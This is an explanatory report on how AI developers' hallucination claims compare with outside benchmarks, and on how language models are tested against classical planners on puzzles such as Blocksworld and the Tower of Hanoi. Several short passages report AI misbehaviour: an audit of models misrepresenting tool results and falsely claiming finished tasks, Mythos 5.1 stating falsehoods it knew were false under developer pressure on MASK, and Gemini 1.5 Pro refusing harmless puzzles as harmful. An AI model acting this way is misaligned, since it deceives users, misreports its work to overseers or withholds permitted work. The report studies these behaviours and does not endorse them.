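Mythos 5 made things up at least twice as often as Opus 4.8 in both sets. Each set had 500 prompts, so chance is very unlikely to explain either gap, though it could explain the two-point difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview on missing tools. Anthropic says the gaps arise because Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer, which helps when it knows the fact but hurts when the information is missing.

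The missing-tool set has the same bias as OpenAI's flagged conversations. Anthropic built it from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had hallucinated, so almost any later model would look better than Opus 4.6. The bias doesn't explain why Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8, because Anthropic didn't choose the prompts based on either model's failures.

### Fable 5 knew more and guessed more

Fable 5 had a net score of 40 on AA-Omniscience when it launched in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). That was seven points above the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, mainly because Fable 5 answered more questions correctly. But it ranked only 15th on avoiding hallucination, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Behold Mythos!*

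Anthropic had disclosed the same pattern in its card, which reported that Mythos 5 gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8 on three of the four sets of recall questions. Opus 4.8 had raised its net scores mainly by abstaining when unsure, whereas Mythos 5 raised them by getting more answers right. The increase in wrong answers was not visible from the net scores alone, but the card's text and charts both showed it.

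Outside figures suggest a large gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a hallucination rate of 50% for Opus 5, 14 points higher than for Opus 4.8, which puts Opus 4.8 at about 36%. Artificial Analysis later gave Fable 5 a rate of 63.6%. These numbers may not be fully comparable. In August, Artificial Analysis listed Opus 5 with an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which imply a rate of about 62% instead of the earlier 50%. A different effort setting or the new grader the company introduced that month might explain the change. Even if such changes accounted for 12 points of the gap, about 16 would remain.

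Fable 5's net score also rose from 40 at launch to 43 in August. Small differences between results from different months are therefore weak evidence of how the models differ.

Artificial Analysis also used Opus 4.8's answers when Fable 5's filters blocked a question, which happened on about 8% of tasks across its index. Most were science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Opus 4.8 got fewer questions right and abstained more often, so using its answers probably gave Fable 5 a slightly lower share of correct answers and a slightly higher abstention rate than the model Anthropic tested as Mythos 5 would have had.

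### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

For the next version, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported results on AA-Omniscience's public questions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 57, slightly lower than Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. In its own test of Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same pattern:

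| AA-Omniscience, first version | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Wrong, out of everything not correct | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Net score | 43 | 43 |

The second row is calculated from the first and third. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers per hundred questions and about 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed the same. That is a small improvement for someone who can check the answers, but probably not for someone who can't.

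Anthropic and Artificial Analysis agree closely on how the model changed, but Anthropic gives it a net score of 57 and Artificial Analysis gives it 43. The public set has only 600 questions, but sampling error would normally explain no more than about seven points of the 14-point gap. Jackson and colleagues chose those questions to give results similar to the full test, so easier questions aren't an obvious explanation either.

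Contamination is one possible cause. The public questions had been online since November 2025, and Mythos 5.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, so its training data could have included them. The filters, the grader or the wording of the instructions could also have contributed. Comparing the model's scores on the public and private questions, with the same grader marking both, would help to separate these causes. Anthropic's figure of 57 can be used to compare Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same way, but not to compare them with other companies' models on the public leaderboard.

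The September card also has fewer hallucination tests. Its honesty section uses one set of recall questions instead of four, and it has no equivalent of the two 500-prompt sets on which Mythos 5 had done badly. Anthropic instead reports an automated audit in which other models put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 investigations, many with several conversations. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less than previous models, and falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often Mythos 5.1 would fail the prompts that Mythos 5 failed.

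However, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models on MASK, a test in the same card that measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. It was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a developer's instructions asked it to. Its reasoning described these claims as false but harmless, so the false statements a user would receive were not caused by missing knowledge.

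Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with gains in coding, reasoning and vision. Fable 5.2 also showed a large gain in factual recall on an outside test, AA-Omniscience. It answers 79% of the revised test's questions correctly, 12 points more than Fable 5.1 scored on the old version. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on the revised test, so the real improvement may be larger. Wrong answers fell from about 24% of all questions to about 12%. Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, so most of the improvement comes from knowing more and a smaller part from guessing less.

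### Google reported recall and left out guessing

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA made by Google's own researchers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered about 55% correctly when Haas and colleagues introduced the test. Google chose which questions to keep, which is a reason for caution, but the questions are public and other companies use them. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports a score of 70.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same test five months later, so the questions don't seem to suit only Google's models.

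Outside results supported the claim that Gemini 3 Pro knew a lot. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that it led AA-Omniscience with a net score of 13, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 10 and Grok 4 at 1. Its accuracy was 54%. But its hallucination rate was 88%, which means that it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions and declined very few. (The article wrongly describes the 88% as a share of all answers.)

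The 72.1% accuracy score doesn't distinguish false answers from declined questions. If the model answered falsely on 88% of the questions it didn't get right, as it did in AA-Omniscience, about 25 of every 100 responses would have been false. Its accuracy would be the same if it had declined all of those questions. Using the test's F-score instead changes little, because the two measures are nearly equal for a model that rarely abstains.

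Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists hallucination as a general limitation of such models but gives no rate. Anthropic's cards are more informative on this point because they show right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. But Google has published unflattering results elsewhere, including Gemini 3 Pro's drop in grounding on the FACTS tests.

### How Gemini's hallucination rate fell

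Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview guessed far less. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed its accuracy at 55%, against 56% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Fable 5's seven-point lead in June implies a net score of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With accuracy of 55%, about 22% of its answers were wrong (55 − 33), and its hallucination rate was therefore

22 / (100 − 55) ≈ 49%.

The rate fell by about 40 points while accuracy barely changed. Per hundred questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro and left about 18 more unanswered or only partly answered. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined 18 of its answers at random, it would have lost about ten right ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only about one fewer right answer. It must have been good at telling which answers were likely to be wrong, unless it had also learned enough new facts to make up for right answers it withheld.

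Gemini 4 reduced hallucination further, with rates of 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon, both at high effort. It is harder to tell whether accuracy suffered this time, because these results come from the revised test. Argon's accuracy of 48% is seven points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's on the old test, but Artificial Analysis had since removed questions that strong models usually got right. If, for example, it had removed 15 of every 100 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered all 15 correctly, that model's accuracy would have fallen from 55% to 47% (40 out of 85) with no change in the model.

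Carbon's accuracy of 58% shows that Google didn't have to give up knowledge to keep the rate low, but both Gemini 4 models still get far fewer questions right than Fable 5.2. Some of that difference may come from caution, since a model that declines a question can't get it right by guessing. Argon declines nearly half the questions. If it had guessed on those and got one in five right, its accuracy would have been about ten points higher, but it would also have given about 40 more wrong answers per hundred questions. Most of the 31-point gap between Argon and Fable 5.2 would remain, so it probably reflects a real difference in knowledge.

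### xAI's claim for Grok 4.1

In November 2025, xAI announced that its Grok 4.1 model hallucinated about a third as often as an earlier model. On a sample of factual questions from real users, with web search on, the hallucination rate fell from about 12% to about 4%. On biographies from FActScore, the share of false claims fell from about 10% to 3%.

Both comparisons measured improvement over Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model than Grok 4. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Grok 4 was one of three models with a net score above zero, and Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth. A comparison with Grok 4 might therefore have shown a smaller improvement.

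Outsiders can repeat xAI's test on biographies, since FActScore is public, but not its test on users' questions, which xAI keeps private. They would need to check how much each model wrote, because FActScore favours short answers. A fall from 10% to 3% would be impressive if the biographies stayed equally detailed, but less so if Grok 4.1 wrote half as much.

Grok 4 gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones on AA-Omniscience, and Vectara found hallucinations in more than 10% of the model's summaries. These results provide only a baseline for xAI's claim, because neither tests Grok 4.1. No later Grok model was in the top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate when AA-Omniscience listed its leaders in September 2026. This is only weak evidence about xAI's progress, since a model can improve a great deal and still miss the top three.

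### An older comparison in Chinese

Most of the tests above are in English. In 2025 the University of Hong Kong's business school compared 37 models in Chinese, measuring both factual errors and failures to follow the instructions or text supplied. Two versions of GPT-5 ranked highest, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

AA-Omniscience ranked the models differently that year, with Claude 4.1 Opus first and GPT-5 at a net score of about −10. Language and scoring may each explain part of the difference. The Hong Kong ranking combines both kinds of error, so a model that handles supplied text well can make up for wrong answers from memory, while AA-Omniscience tests only memory. The Hong Kong study also came out before Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, so it did not test Google's and xAI's claims about those models. Its main use is as a reminder that an English ranking may not hold for someone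 who asks in Chinese.

### Claims and outside results

| Developer's claim | Developer's measure | Outside result | Same direction? | Similar size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 gives more right answers than Opus 4.8, but usually more wrong ones too | Recall questions without search | Fable 5 first for accuracy, 15th for avoiding hallucination | Yes | Unclear, because the outside test and settings changed |
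| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 gives more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5, with a similar net score | Public AA-Omniscience questions | Fable 5.1 gives 1.8 points more of each, with the same net score as Fable 5 | Yes | Yes for the change in net score, but Anthropic's score is 57 and the outside score 43 |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 invents inputs less often | Automated audit | AA-Omniscience doesn't test this | Unknown | Unknown |
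| Google: Gemini 3 Pro scores 72.1% | SimpleQA Verified | Accuracy of 54% and the top net score on AA-Omniscience, with a hallucination rate of 88% | Yes for recall | Not comparable, because the questions differ |
| xAI: Grok 4.1 hallucinates about a third as often as Grok 4 Fast | Private user questions with search, and FActScore | Results for Grok 4 show only the earlier position | Unknown | Unknown |

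## How is planning tested on problems with checkable solutions?

A program can check a plan without an answer key or a second language model to judge the wording, but only if the problem has exact rules. Planning researchers have therefore long used small artificial worlds, most famously Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table.

### A plan for four blocks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four blocks. At the start, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one.

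Besides its objects, starting state and goal, a formal planning problem has a set of actions. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block, or stack it on another block. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it happens, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. This plan works:

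| Step | Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Hand empty, yellow clear and on orange | Hand holds yellow, orange is clear |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Hand holds yellow | Yellow on the table, hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Hand empty, orange clear and on the table | Hand holds orange |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Hand holds orange, red clear | Orange on red, hand empty |

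Suppose a model leaves out the second step and picks up the orange block right after unstacking the yellow one. Its plan fails at step 2, because the hand still holds the yellow block and must be empty to pick up another.

A validator finds this fault by simulating the plan. It keeps a list of the facts that are currently true, checks each action's preconditions against the list, and updates the list with the action's effects. If a precondition isn't met, the plan is invalid from that step on. If all the preconditions are met, the validator checks whether the goal is true after the last action. A plan that stacked the orange block on the yellow one would pass every step but fail this last check.

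VAL, a validator that dates from 2004, does this for problems written in PDDL, the formal notation introduced earlier. In PDDL, the action of picking up a block looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (on-table ?b) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (clear ?b))
               (not (on-table ?b)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The variable ?b can stand for any block. A second file lists the blocks, the goal and the facts that are true at the start.

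### Valid plans and shortest plans

GPT-4 solved the four-block problem in six steps, because it also moved the red block to the table, which wasn't necessary. A test that accepts any valid plan counts this as a success, but a test of optimal planning, which asks for the shortest or cheapest plan, doesn't. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measure the difference as

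optimality gap = (length of the plan − length of the shortest plan) / length of the shortest plan.

GPT-4's gap here is (6 − 4)/4, or 50%. For simple problems, Bohnet's team could calculate the shortest length directly. If the blocks of the goal tower start in separate towers and the bottom one can stay where it is, then

shortest length = 2 × blocks lying on top of the goal blocks + 2 × (goal blocks − 1).

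In the example, one block lies on top of the two goal blocks, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. This shortcut does not work when the goal blocks cover each other. A valid plan is usually easy to find in Blocksworld, since a planner can put every block on the table and build the goal from there. However, no known method quickly finds the shortest plan for every large problem.

### PlanBench

Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their co-authors released the first version of PlanBench in 2022. Its best-known part has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and the shortest solution to each problem takes 2 to 16 steps. Five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways, so a search program can examine them all almost instantly. PlanBench also has a Logistics world, in which trucks and planes deliver packages.

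The benchmark has eight kinds of task. Two require a plan, one accepting any valid plan and the other only an optimal one. The rest test related skills, such as checking a given plan, predicting the result of a series of actions, or replanning after an unexpected change. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 34% of the 600 problems and an optimal plan for 33%. It correctly predicted the result of a series of actions only 32% of the time, which suggests that it often failed to track where the blocks were.

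GPT-4 was unreliable even on an easier task. Each prompt contained a solved problem, followed by the same problem with only the order of its goals changed. GPT-4 could have scored 100% by copying the plan from the example, but it scored 77%.

Because a program generates the problems, evaluators can make new ones whenever they suspect contamination. But Valmeekam's group kept testing new models on the same 600 problems, partly to compare results across years, so later models may have been trained on some of them.

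### Disguising the names

A model could also do well because it has read many descriptions of people stacking blocks. To test for this, PlanBench includes obfuscated problems, which have the same structure but different names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) traces the idea to a "Mystery" domain by the planning researcher Drew McDermott. The version for language models, Mystery Blocksworld, uses ordinary but misleading words, which *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists beside the originals:

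| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up | Attack |
| Put down | Succumb |
| Unstack | Feast |
| Stack | Overcome |
| Clear | Province |
| On the table | Planet |
| Hand empty | Harmony |
| Holding | Pain |
| On top of | Craves |

In this version, attacking an object requires "province", "planet" and "harmony", and results in "pain". Another version uses random strings of letters and numbers. A classical planner, a search program built for formally specified problems, works equally well on all three versions because it uses only the problems' structure. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the problems with misleading words and 2% of those with random strings, according to an earlier version of the benchmark paper, *PlanBench* (2022). Valmeekam's group concluded that GPT-4's score on the plain problems came more from pattern matching than from reasoning.

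The main objection is that obfuscation also makes the text harder to read. Someone who can easily stack blocks might still forget that "planet" means "on the table". A low score could therefore mean either that the model had relied on familiar text or that it could plan but mixed up the strange names. A high score is easier to interpret, because the names can't have helped.

The disguise can also cause failures unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems on the grounds that doing so would be harmful, presumably because they use words like "attack" and "pain".

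Giving the model a dictionary partly separates the two explanations. When the prompt explained how to translate the Mystery terms back into Blocksworld, GPT-4's score rose only to 10%. Not knowing what the terms meant was therefore not the whole problem, though having to translate every step may have made the task harder. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a clearer case of reliance on familiar patterns. Its language model, trained to write plans, solved none of the disguised problems and tended to answer with the ordinary Blocksworld actions, even though the prompt had replaced them.

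Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names for facts, such as "clear", and left the rest of each problem unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% when all of them were replaced. The model never refused to answer, but more of its actions were badly formed or impossible at that point in the plan. The names clearly affected the score, but this experiment can't show whether the original names had helped the model recall patterns or just made the facts easier to track.

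Changing the names in a planning problem doesn't always disguise it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, read the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it regularly recognised Blocksworld from its structure, even when the names were random strings. A model that solves a disguised version of a famous problem may therefore still be relying partly on memory.

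### OpenAI's o1 in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, which it described as a reasoning model and "a new level of AI capability". Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested them on the 600 Blocksworld problems (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). The table combines their results with those from a longer follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). None of the prompts included a solved example.

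| System | Plain names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | Under 1% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 1% | Not reported |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI's description fits the results in the first two columns. No earlier model had reached 5% on the misleading words, with or without a solved example, so o1-preview's 53% was a large improvement. Its score still fell by nearly half when only the names changed. The further drop with random strings is harder to interpret, because those prompts also used PDDL instead of ordinary English.

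o1-preview had more trouble with longer plans. It solved only 24% of 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 steps. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

Valmeekam's group also made 100 problems impossible by adding a goal that contradicted the others. The group notes that o1 was launched with a claim that it could now identify unsolvable problems. When the problems used plain names, o1-preview said that 27% of them were impossible and gave an empty plan for 19%. For the other 54%, it gave a full plan that couldn't have worked, which is the planning equivalent of making up an answer instead of abstaining.

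With random strings, o1-preview recognised only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. If half of a set of such problems had no solution, a verdict of "impossible" would be right only about 58% of the time (16 / 27.5). With plain names, it never called a solvable problem impossible, so that verdict was much more trustworthy.

Running o1-preview on a hundred problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. On the plain problems, o1-preview took 40 seconds on average, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. The results may understate what the full o1 could do, because the preview appeared to have a cap on its reasoning. All the language models in the table are now old.

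### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Apple researchers argued that reasoning models have a more basic limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. The Tower of Hanoi, which drew the most attention, has three pegs and a stack of disks. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

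The models handled small stacks well, began to fail at seven or eight disks, and solved almost nothing beyond that. They reasoned for longer as the puzzles got harder, but for less time near the point of collapse, even though they had plenty of their token allowance left. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason.

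Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of the reply's arguments was that models run out of room to write the answer. At about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves would take this many tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | About 300 |
| 8 | 255 | About 2,600 |
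| 10 | 1,023 | About 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | About 82,000 |

Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens, so they could not write out a full answer to a 13-disk puzzle. But most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine disks, when the answer still fitted easily within the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this in a corrected version and argues instead that models cut their answers short. In one outsider's test, a model wrote that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early can't explain answers that contain an illegal move. In a revised version of the Apple paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255.

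Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and in a small number of trials they nearly always got it right. This shows that the models knew the method, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point and say that they wanted to test reasoning without tools.

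Lawsen's strongest point was about River Crossing, another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Apple had counted the models' answers as failures. A validator doesn't catch this kind of mistake because it only checks whether a given plan works, and no plan works for an impossible puzzle. Apple removed those puzzles, along with Hanoi stacks of more than 12 disks. Its team stands by the conclusion because the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

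### What later tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing, and the model could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It also had little trouble with the two-seat puzzles, including the three-pair version that the models Apple tested had failed. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs therefore didn't predict difficulty well, and not all reasoning models failed at three pairs.

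The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. The team asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Output limits therefore can't fully explain the failures.

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small chance of error at each move could explain part of the collapse. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. If it made its first mistake after about 40 moves on average, regardless of the puzzle's size, it would have failed about half of them. Its error rate per move must therefore have been higher on the larger puzzles.

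Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in how a model picks out the relevant earlier text build up as a task gets longer, and that the answer goes wrong once they pass a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the amount of noise, and q, which reflects how many plausible wrong outputs there are. For a task of length c, when q is 2, it simplifies to

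accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²)).

If r is 1/20,000, accuracy is almost 100% for 50 moves, 86% for 100, 39% for 200 and 12% for 400. Noise that grows steadily can therefore cause a seemingly sudden collapse in accuracy.

To test this, Raju and Netrapalli gave three models an explicit rule for choosing each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the results well. A good fit doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is right, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. But the experiment does show that a model can fail at this puzzle even when it doesn't have to find a plan.

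If the trouble lies in carrying out a long procedure, checking each step should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave every move to a separate model call, which saw only what it needed for that move. They repeated each call until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If each call is right with probability p and its errors are independent, the chance of choosing the right move is at least

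1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. With p = 99% and no voting, a model would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. Requiring a lead of three votes would give it about a one-in-three chance of finishing without a mistake, and requiring a lead of four would raise that to about 99%. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, using a fairly small model that didn't reason at length before answering.

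Voting works only if the right move is the most common answer. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this was true for the Tower of Hanoi but not for Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of pieces swap places. They supplied the solution method for both. In Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on every step. In large Checkers puzzles, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few, so extra votes only confirmed the wrong move. When the model wrote out several future steps before choosing the next one, it could solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side (195 moves), compared with 11 (143 moves) when it worked on each step alone.

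Apple was right that these models failed at long puzzles, but the failures are weak evidence that they couldn't plan. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple known method, so a long solution mostly tests whether a model can follow that method without making a mistake. That ability still matters to anyone who needs a model to produce hundreds of exact steps without tools. Newer models can also solve longer problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size without help, and Corrêa and colleagues found that the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 can write valid plans of several hundred steps for a range of other problems.

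## Can current models plan as well as dedicated planning programs?

Until 2025, language models could compete with classical planners (search programs built for planning) only on small puzzles. The best models now match them on one demanding set of 360 problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans for 245, and the strongest planner solved 234. Planners still use far less computing and offer guarantees that a language model can't.

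### A test with 360 new problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared three models with LAMA, a well-known planner from 2010. In 2026 they added more models and planners and retitled the study *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

The problems are set in eight domains, or artificial worlds, from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The team generated 45 new problems for each domain, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each prompt contained the problem in PDDL, a checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other domains. Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or write a program to solve it. VAL, the plan validator, checked every answer. The planners had up to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each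 problem.

| System | Solved, original names | Solved, obfuscated names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | Unaffected |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | Unaffected |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, solved ten times as many problems as GPT-4.1, released that April. Much of the improvement is probably because GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.1, reasons at length before answering.

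These problems are much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld compared with at most five. 477 blocks can be arranged in more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, so no program could examine every arrangement. LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan had 1,194 steps. Bohnet and colleagues attribute plans of that length to the language models, but the table in the original study lists the 1,194-step plan as LAMA's. The models did write several valid plans of more than 500 steps. If mistakes were independent, a model would need to make fewer than about one per 700 steps to have an even chance of completing a 500-step plan correctly.

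The team drew bolder conclusions as it added newer models. In November 2025 it described GPT-5 as competitive with LAMA and said it wasn't claiming that language models could replace planners. The title of the 2026 paper compares language models with the best planners available. That claim depends on Gemini 3.1 Pro, because GPT-5 solved 29 fewer problems than Scorpion Maidu.

### Large differences between domains

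GPT-5 and LAMA finished one problem apart, but they were good at different things:

| Domain | Task | Largest problem | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 477 blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor with robots | 899 tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 |
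| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors in a lift | 470 passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and send images from a planet | 29 rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked places | 78 boxes | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 474 spanners | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |

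GPT-5 solved every Spanner problem and LAMA solved a third of them. In Spanner, a worker walks one way along a path to a gate, so a worker who arrives with too few spanners can't go back for more. Each spanner can tighten only one nut. LAMA guides its search with estimates that ignore what an action uses up, so they treat one spanner as enough for every nut. A model that finds the simple solution, picking up every spanner on the way, can apply it to a problem of any size.

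In Rovers, GPT-5 solved 14 problems to LAMA's 34. It also solved fewer in Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) found that reasoning models became steadily less reliable on simplified Sokoban puzzles as solutions grew beyond 25 moves. Giving the models tools to read, check and solve PDDL problems helped only modestly. Monti et al. suggest that the models have trouble counting characters and tracking long sequences of simple changes, and a planner can't help if the model gives it the wrong starting position.

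The choice of domains therefore has a large effect on the totals. Without Spanner, LAMA would lead GPT-5 by 189 to 160. Most of the eight domains also have a simple strategy that works on problems of any size. In Miconic, for example, a lift that fetches and delivers one passenger at a time will always succeed. The results may be less favourable to language models in domains without such a strategy. The competition has used many other domains, including airport ground traffic and the flow of oil products through pipelines, but Corrêa and colleagues say testing them all would cost too much.

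The differences also make it attractive to combine GPT-5 with LAMA. On at least 105 of the 360 problems, one of them found a solution and the other didn't. A user who ran LAMA first and gave GPT-5 only the problems that LAMA failed would solve at least 257, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro or any of the planners solved alone. VAL can check GPT-5's plans with little computation, so the user wouldn't have to trust them.

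### Is Gemini's lead over the planners real?

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, a lead of 3.1 percentage points. By the formula given earlier for comparing two systems on the same questions, chance is an unlikely explanation for this lead only if there are fewer than about 31 problems that one system solved and the other didn't. For two such different systems, there are probably many more, so their results are best treated as a tie.

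The choice of planner also affects the comparison. LAMA ran only the first stage of its search, which stops at the first plan it finds. Scorpion Maidu solved 30 more problems than LAMA under the same limits. Picking the best of the study's three planners for each domain would solve 253 problems, eight more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. That figure favors the planners somewhat, because a user wouldn't know in advance which one to pick, but a user could run all three at once on only three processor cores.

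Corrêa and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 but no Claude model, and Google and OpenAI have both since released stronger models. The best models of late 2026 may well solve more than 245 tasks, but this study can't show how many more.

### Obfuscated names and recognised puzzles

In a Communications of the ACM essay on GPT-4's planning, Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind PlanBench, compared the model to a job candidate who has studied a bank of interview questions. His evidence was that GPT-4's results collapsed on obfuscated problems.

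Newer models do much better on this test. When random strings replaced all the names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 59% as many problems as it had with the original names, GPT-5 74% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept 94% of its total, but it used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated problems. Its results in some domains changed much more than its total. It solved 28 obfuscated Blocksworld problems, up from 21 with the original names, but only 9 obfuscated Miconic problems, down from 23. Each model had only one attempt at each problem, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

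Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld despite the random names, and Corrêa and colleagues found signs in its reasoning that it had also identified three other domains. Recognising a puzzle this way takes some understanding of its rules, but it doesn't show that the model could have solved an unfamiliar one.

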